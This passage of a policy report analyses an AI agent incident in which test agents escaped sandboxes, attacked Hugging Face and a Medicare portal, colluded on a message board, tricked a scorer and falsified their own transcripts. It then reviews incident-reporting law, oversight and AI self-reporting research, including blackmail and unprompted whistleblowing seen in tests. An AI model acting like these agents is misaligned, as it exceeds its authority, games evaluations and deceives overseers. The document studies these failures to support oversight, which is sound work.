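These problems matter least for message counts, which a simple program can produce, and for quoted passages, which a person can check against the transcript. The weakest findings are the negative ones, such as the small number of attempts to deceive humans and the absence of large alterations. These depend on Sol's search for such cases, and a person can't check a passage that Sol never flagged. A bias in the agents' favour would make these findings too reassuring.

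A model from another developer would also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones as Sol. The investigators could also plant altered transcripts among the real ones and count how many each model found, to learn how far to trust a search that found nothing. With six days on site, they had little time for such checks, and METR judged that a similar investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI help.

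### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI decided how long the investigators had and what data they could see. It first planned to give them two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, they received about 200 others and, late on the last day, the full copy of the message board. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the transcripts were.

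On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they measured this by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and agreed that the selected transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search whose terms the investigators knew. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and identified the likely author of six more.

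The comparison worked because the two records covered the same events, so a missing transcript left messages without an author. Both records came from OpenAI, but to hide an omission, OpenAI would have had to trim them in matching ways. The investigators did not learn until this last visit that agents had successfully falsified transcripts. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public might never have heard about the falsification from the investigators.

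OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions, which covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add

The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and plans to fix the problem, so the investigators could say very little about the company, although they could say a great deal about the agents.

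The dates had a similar effect. The period OpenAI set ran from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator control of the software service, to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. This left out the message boards from May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Even within the period, nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps from the days in between.

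The investigators also could not question the research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too. Locking up such a model has a good safety reason, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the test with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also capped verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning at 30 in the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the rest for the public version and marked the paraphrases. Outside readers therefore depend on the investigators' interpretation of some passages, and in a few cases the investigators were unsure what a passage meant.

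Some protections remained. METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a description in the text. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR also took no payment for the work apart from the free computing credits.

### Was it a good precedent?

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. OpenAI brought in outsiders before it had finished its own investigation. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, made nine researchers available for detailed conversations during a busy period, and let them run unusually large volumes of analysis. When they complained about missing data, OpenAI provided more, showing that the investigators could influence what they saw.

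METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It disclosed in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

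Critics argue that the terms were too restrictive for the exercise to count as independent. Goyal and colleagues cite it as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents. They point out that the only external investigation was limited to three people, six days and seven agreed questions, with no access to the main model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She was speaking of evaluators in general, but METR's footnote describes that cost from an evaluator's point of view.

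The investigation did change what the public knows. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. The difference matters for correcting the fault because better protection of the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive its examiner. METR's conclusion also relies on Sol's reading, but the investigators were able to support it with quotations from many agents.

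The exercise was a real improvement over a report by OpenAI alone, at least on the agents' behaviour. The critics have a stronger case on the company's behaviour, because the agreement kept the investigators away from the ignored warnings and OpenAI could have refused them a second visit. Staff may also be more guarded with the next investigators after Korbak's dismissal.

### Who controlled each piece of evidence

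The last column of this table lists changes that would have reduced the control held by the party being judged, though none would make the evidence infallible.

| Evidence | Who controlled it | What would have made it independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's server logs | Hugging Face, though the intruders had access to parts of its systems | Already independent of OpenAI. An outside copy of the logs would also guard against tampering by the intruders and against Hugging Face's interest in its own reputation |
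| OpenAI's alerts from May to July, and the decisions on them | OpenAI | An investigator with the right to read the alert records and question the staff who responded |
| Agents' transcripts | The agents, which falsified some entries, and OpenAI, which stored and selected them | A live copy on a machine that neither the agents nor the research team could change, with the investigator choosing the sample |
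| Message board | The agents, which wrote it and later controlled its host system, and OpenAI, which copied it | Regular copies during the tests, held by an outside body |
| Analysis of the transcripts | METR and Redwood, using a model that OpenAI built and supplied | A repeat by another developer's model, with planted alterations to measure what each model misses |
| The main research model | OpenAI, which locked it away | Supervised tests on a secure copy, designed by the investigators |
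| Conversations with OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, as their employer | Confidential interviews, with legal protection against retaliation |
| METR and Redwood's public report | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redaction right | A neutral person to rule on disputed redactions, and a right of access that does not depend on OpenAI's goodwill |
| OpenAI's technical report | OpenAI | An outside check of its claims against the original records before publication |

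## Setting up incident and near-miss reporting

OpenAI decided for itself when and how much to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack. Incident reporting laws are meant to take that decision away from the developer. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do this for some incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires incident reporting from companies that train frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is closely similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with it. Article 73 applies to AI systems in uses that the Act classes as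 high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

METR compared the American laws and the code of practice in a summary updated in July 2026. This section lists METR's figures for New York and the code alongside the statutory deadlines in SB 53 and Article 73.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
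| RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | New York's Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident" involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |

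### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
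- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

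The EU's threshold for harm is much lower. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. A common explanation is that the breach happened during a test, but the law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's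 AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

The better explanation is that the breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of that clause and found them all open to argument.

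The first element is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood later found falsified transcripts, which make the case for this element look stronger. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which does not count as "monitoring" because it never read the transcripts.

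The clause also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest part to satisfy. The agents attacked a real company without human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the definition describes, but the damage was far below the scale it requires. Almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe a little, and the statute doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

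Snow's reading is therefore defensible, but the text doesn't require it. The larger problem is that the developer has to apply this test before any report exists. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. The outside investigators did not learn of the successful falsifications until mid-August. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce this kind of information, but that SB 53 requires the developer to have it before the duty to report begins.

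Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called in August 2026 for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The European code might have worked better, since it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty covered only the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

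### Whether near misses count

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

The AI laws would mostly not cover such a warning. In SB 53, only the deception clause can apply when nobody has come to harm, and New York's law has the same definition. Under the code of practice, a developer's report should include patterns from its monitoring, which could cover near misses, but the report is only made after a serious incident. The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was broader. It would have required a report when a model acted on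 its own without a user's request, or when a developer's technical controls failed critically, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

AI developers have near misses to report. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes, fabricating results and trying to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their internal models and non-public information. Without that access, outsiders would probably not know about many of these incidents.

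The main practical difficulty is the volume of reports. OpenAI's search for past incidents covered what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If every command that a sandbox blocked counted as a near miss, the receiving office could not read all the reports. Arnold and Llerena propose a duty to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. That is the right aim, but it leaves the developer to judge what counts as unexpected.

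A trigger that staff can observe would be harder to argue away. For example, a law could require a prompt report whenever an agent does any of the following without permission:

- reaches a computer outside its sandbox
- uses a password that nobody issued to it
- alters the record of its own actions
- enters another organisation's system

The borrowed-password case from the first section would qualify for reporting on its second day, without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk. Blocked attempts could go into a monthly count, with a few described in detail. Those counts would be a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that monitors its agents more closely will find more attempts.

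### Who may file

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and lets any member of the public report them too. The state's online portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from both. This gives the state a source of information that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face, for example, could have filed a report on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. But under the statute, Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, so it could leave the public's reports unread.

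Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must inform the system's provider first, and then the authorities. This order helps the provider fix the fault quickly, but also gives it time to prepare its account. The code of practice asks developers to tell customers and users how to report incidents.

In Britain and the EU, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach must assess it and often report it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the assessment is the same when no human attacker is involved. These duties help only when an incident involves personal data and the organisation has noticed the breach.

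Anyone can also submit reports to public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automatic news monitor. These sources are useful for harms that people outside a company can see, such as fraud with cloned voices or a chatbot's dangerous advice. They also preserve cases that companies might prefer people to forget. But a sandbox escape inside a developer won't appear in them until somebody discloses it. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in May 2026, but a reader searching such a database in July would not have found the case.

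A developer's absence from an incident database is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and Meta has since disclosed one too. A count of public incidents would have made these companies look less safe than those that had disclosed nothing.

### Who receives the report

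The United States faced this question after the TWA crash. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up its own programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has split the work between three bodies ever since:

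1. NASA receives confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts may call the reporter for details, then remove anything that would identify the person, and publish warnings and a searchable database. NASA has no power to punish an airline or a pilot.
2. The FAA pays for the system, writes the safety rules and enforces them.
3. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It can't fine anybody or change a rule, so it has no past regulatory decisions of its own to defend.

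The reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and has received more than two million since it opened. Filing is voluntary, and most reports are one person's account, which NASA does not investigate. The reports can therefore show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. Airlines must separately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, so the voluntary reports supplement a mandatory system.

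California's SB 53 only partly separates receiving incident reports from penalising companies. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General sues for penalties, but either may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government. The law does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the incidents anonymised and combined. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

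Removing names from reports would protect people who report AI incidents less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a technical description could identify the company and perhaps the researcher. The body receiving the reports could publish only the fault and the remedy, without the details of the event, but other developers would then learn less.

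### How fast

On 19 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

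| Period | Length | What held up the news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had no internal record of the breach until its security team documented it, by 12 August at the latest |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency that runs Medicare had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

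A deadline that starts at discovery limits only the time between discovery and reporting. If the breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. Neither law would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and the deadline would never start for a developer that never searched. A reporting deadline should therefore be paired with a duty to monitor, including some minimum standard for what the developer checks.

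The last nine days were partly the government's fault. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. After a weekend, they spent two more days confirming that the weakness was real. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the email reached people whose job was to fix a website and who would not see why it mattered that an AI agent had broken in. A named contact on duty at all hours and a form with a box for "an AI system did this" would have cost very little.

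OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In the EU, Article 73 already lets a provider file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Under the code of practice, the developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

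SB 53 requires only one report, which must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later. An early deadline is most useful when a fuller report must follow, because developers often don't know the cause in the first few days.

### What protection the reporter gets

The FAA encourages pilots to report by giving up some of its power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

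- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident
- it did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

The FAA can still investigate using radar data or witnesses and put the violation on the pilot's record, but it can't use the NASA report as evidence except in cases of accidents and crimes. The pilot gives up very little by reporting, and the FAA can still act against reckless or repeat offenders.

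EU Regulation 376/2014 makes the same idea a general rule, called "just culture". Aviation staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. The regulation protects people from punishment for actions and decisions that match their training and experience, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Member states generally may not prosecute an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Employers may not use a report against the staff it names, unless the case involves wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

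Critics could object that immunity would shield a negligent AI developer. The aviation schemes don't fully answer this objection, because they mainly protect individuals, while the AI laws require a company to report on itself. Pilots also have a personal reason to report a confusing chart, since they may have to fly that approach again, whereas a company's main reason to disclose a problem is often that someone else may find out.

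The FAA's separate scheme for airlines is a closer comparison, and its record supports the critics. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the scheme to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline was still flying uninspected planes. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The rules already excluded a case like this, but the supervisor responsible for applying them was too close to the airline.

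Immunity for AI developers would therefore have to be narrow, and someone other than the developer's usual contact should decide whether it applies. A just-culture rule would probably protect the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June against stopping the ExploitGym run from punishment, if the decision fitted their training. The company would have a weaker claim to protection, because it had several warnings before the attack. It would probably also lose protection over the Medicare portal, since it waited at least 29 days.

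SB 53 gives developers confidentiality but no immunity. Australia may go further. Its government plans to legislate in 2027 to make reporting of AI breaches mandatory, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that notify promptly should receive some protection from penalties. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Protecting employees who report against their company's wishes is a separate question for whistleblower law.

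Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from confidential reports. The case for copying the system rests more on the specific hazards that reports revealed and on how many people have been willing to file them.

### Who investigates

An overseer learns from a report that something happened, but usually not why. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the reporting clauses give it no power to demand transcripts or question staff. The California Attorney General has opened his own investigation into the Hugging Face attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

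In Europe, the developer investigates first. The code of practice requires an analysis of the root cause and the chain of events. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule is important for AI because a developer can retrain or delete a model within days and destroy the best evidence of why it misbehaved.

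After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed in July 2026 that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, a deeper investigation of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigators would first establish what the agents did: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other conditions. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

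Investigators would need more access for this than developers normally give. METR asked for:

- permission to run every model involved and recreate the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident happened
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for similar incidents

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggested a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

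In August, OpenAI gave METR much less access than this. METR could not use the main model or study how the behaviour arose in training. Developers would still set such terms under METR's proposal, because it relies on companies to cooperate and gives no one the power to compel them.

A standing body modelled on the NTSB would not need an invitation to investigate. The NTSB can subpoena records, and it takes charge of the flight recorders. It relies on the manufacturer and the airline to help gather the facts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but they take no part in its analysis or its decision on the probable cause. METR's agreement with OpenAI had no such separation between fact-gathering and analysis.

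Australia may come closest to creating such a body. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it plans a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models, and its AI Safety Institute will carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of investigating serious AI incidents. Many people with that experience work for the developers.

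## Using reports that AI systems make themselves

The outside investigators first saw the Hugging Face transcripts more than two weeks after the attack ended, but the agents had been present at every step. If on 8 July one of them had told a person at OpenAI about the message board, staff could have stopped the run before any agent found a Hugging Face password.

In experiments, OpenAI has trained models to admit their own breaches, and other researchers have given models a way to alert a person. In tests, some models have also contacted regulators and journalists without being asked, which their developers did not intend.

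### Why no agent raised the alarm

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. The few it found gave ordinary reasons for staying silent. One noticed exposed passwords and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised evidence of a real security breach, then wrote: "We can notify? No user." A third concluded that it had no way to report outside its sandbox, and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, which meant telling the agents carrying out the attack.

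A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another that kept using stolen access but would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two more that "walked away", one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". These refusals did not help at the time, because the agents did not tell a person and the attack continued. A monitor that searched transcripts for refusals might have alerted people to the attack.

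The lack of a channel doesn't fully explain the silence. One agent found working email credentials in a sandbox the agents had hijacked, and proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face passwords vetoed this as social engineering. So at least some agents knew of a way to reach a human, but METR reports no proposal to use it for a warning. Sending a warning that way would also have meant using someone else's account without authorisation.

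The incident shows what these agents did without a proper way to report, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with one.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make a model report on itself. After the model answers a user, the operator asks it for a confession. The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

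During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats loses no reward by admitting it. The FAA offers similar protection to pilots who report their mistakes to NASA. This protection may be harder to maintain outside the experiment. If a developer uses confessions to find bad behaviour and then trains it away, the model could learn that confessing leads to penalties.

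In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, deception and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of breaches left unconfessed would be about 9 percent if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, but 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them. An overseer needs to know this share because it is the chance that the model will fail to confess a real breach.

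Another experiment is more encouraging. OpenAI deliberately trained models on scores from a weaker model that was easy to fool. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. The weak judge also scored the models' confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the models admitted nearly every breach. Confessing was apparently an easier way to score well than inventing a second deception to hide the first.

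This is also why the method can work when nobody knows whether the model broke a rule. OpenAI assumes that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that would convince a judge. The Hugging Face agents give some reason to doubt that this always holds, since they spent days developing ways to fake evidence for a scorer they only imagined. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

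OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from a model that was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. That is better than deliberate concealment, but it leaves the overseer just as uninformed. In the borrowed-password case from the first section, an agent that believed the second server was approved would honestly report that it had followed every instruction. The developer also decides when to ask for a confession and who reads it. Confessions can help its staff find faults, but they do not by themselves stop a manager from concealing them.

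### Giving a model someone to tell

Companies that worry their employees might do harm often give them a safe way to raise grievances instead. *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions* applied this idea to AI models, along with reminders of company rules. The researchers used a simulated workplace from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail an employee. They tested whether models would use an escalation channel instead of blackmail.

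One of the testers later summarised the results in a comment on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Models used the channel more when it seemed likely to work, for instance when reports triggered an immediate review or went to an external team, or when there was evidence that the channel had worked before. Warnings that breaking the rules would have bad consequences, such as termination, also had more effect across all the models.

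These results are useful for designing a reporting channel, but they don't show that models will report wrongdoing truthfully. In the blackmail scenario, the model has a complaint about its own treatment, and the channel gives it another way to pursue that complaint. An agent that sees other agents attack a company has no personal stake like this in reporting them. The scenario is also artificial, as Anthropic stresses.

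A reporting channel for the Hugging Face agents would have needed to be separate from the message board, have a recipient who was available when no user was present, and lead to quick decisions. OpenAI now has a rule for deciding quickly on alerts from its monitoring systems. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule could apply to an agent's own report.

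OpenAI is also training models to recognise broken or impossible tasks, and to ask for clarification or stop safely instead of looking for a workaround. This training could have removed much of the motive for the attack, because most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's list of new training measures does not include teaching agents to report other agents.

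### When models contact outsiders

Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made this behaviour widely known. According to the passage Willison quotes, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement when testers showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it to do something like "take initiative".

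In one test, the model worked for an invented pharmaceutical company and found evidence that someone had manipulated clinical trial data. It sent detailed documentation to the US drug regulator, the financial regulator and a newsroom, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Anthropic said such behaviour was not new and had appeared only in tests that gave models unusually broad access to tools and told them to take initiative. The tests show that the model could act this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

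In 2026, *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested openly available models in 128 scenarios across 16 domains. The models processed confidential documents under instructions that conflicted with values such as public welfare. The highest rate at which they overrode those instructions was 47.7 percent. This figure includes leaking data and tampering with evidence as well as whistleblowing, so it is a better measure of disobedience than of useful reporting, since a source that tampers with evidence weakens its own case.

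*Why did my model do that* examined the motives of the model Kimi K2.5. The model was asked to improve an email to investors, but company files showed that the company's main client used the product to monitor and target whole populations. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes just did as asked. The researchers considered several explanations, including concern for the investors and obedience to an instruction the model had inferred from the documents. They found that ethical concern about surveillance was the largest single driver.

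An overseer needs to know why a model made a report, because the reason affects how easily someone else could produce the same report. If a model reports whatever its documents seem to call for, anyone who can give it a document can make it accuse somebody. In the drug-trial test, the company and its fraud were invented, and the model reported them as real. A competitor or a resentful employee could plant false files in the same way.

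### When the witness is a copy

The models in these tests mostly reported wrongdoing by people. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent would have had to report other agents, about 95 percent of which were copies of a single model. The comparison shows that having many AI witnesses may be a much weaker safeguard than it seems. It doesn't prove that AI systems protect each other, because different models and instructions could explain the difference in behaviour.

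If each of the 700 agents in the attack had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent was less than one in a thousand (0.99^700). So either each agent was far less likely to report, or something they had in common kept them all quiet. In both cases, running more copies of the same model would have added little protection.

The agents had much in common, including their training, their type of task and the lack of an obvious person to tell. They also influenced each other. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. When METR's AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, they found a wish to help peers or the collective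 in 21 of them.

Even a model from another developer may have been trained on similar data or with similar rewards. Training can also distort the reports directly. Rewarding a model for every alarm can teach it to raise false ones, and reducing its reward when an alarm delays a task can teach it to stay silent.

*Do AI models want to be monitored* provides a test for such effects. It instructs models to report misbehaviour in their own reasoning, and varies whether using the reporting tools is optional, compulsory or tied to the model's evaluation. The model can also switch off the monitoring. A model that reports only when its evaluation depends on reporting is a poor source for overseers, who mostly need to know what it does at other times.

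### False accusations and unauthorised action

The main argument for AI whistleblowers is that they can read more than any human employee could. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that AI agents inside a company can read its files and staff messages, and that AI monitors can read the logs of people and of other AI systems. The essay argues that developers could probably train models to investigate misconduct and match their claims to the evidence, though nobody has seriously tried to do so yet.

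The same scale makes false accusations a serious problem. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, of which 100 contain a serious breach. Its agents report 90 percent of the breaches but also raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the other sessions. The company receives 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about one report in twelve correct.

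A false report does little harm when a program can check it against a login record within seconds, but much more when it accuses a named person of fraud and has already reached a newsroom. Even a correct report can expose private information about patients, customers or colleagues who had no part in the wrongdoing, and nobody can take the documents back once the model has sent them.

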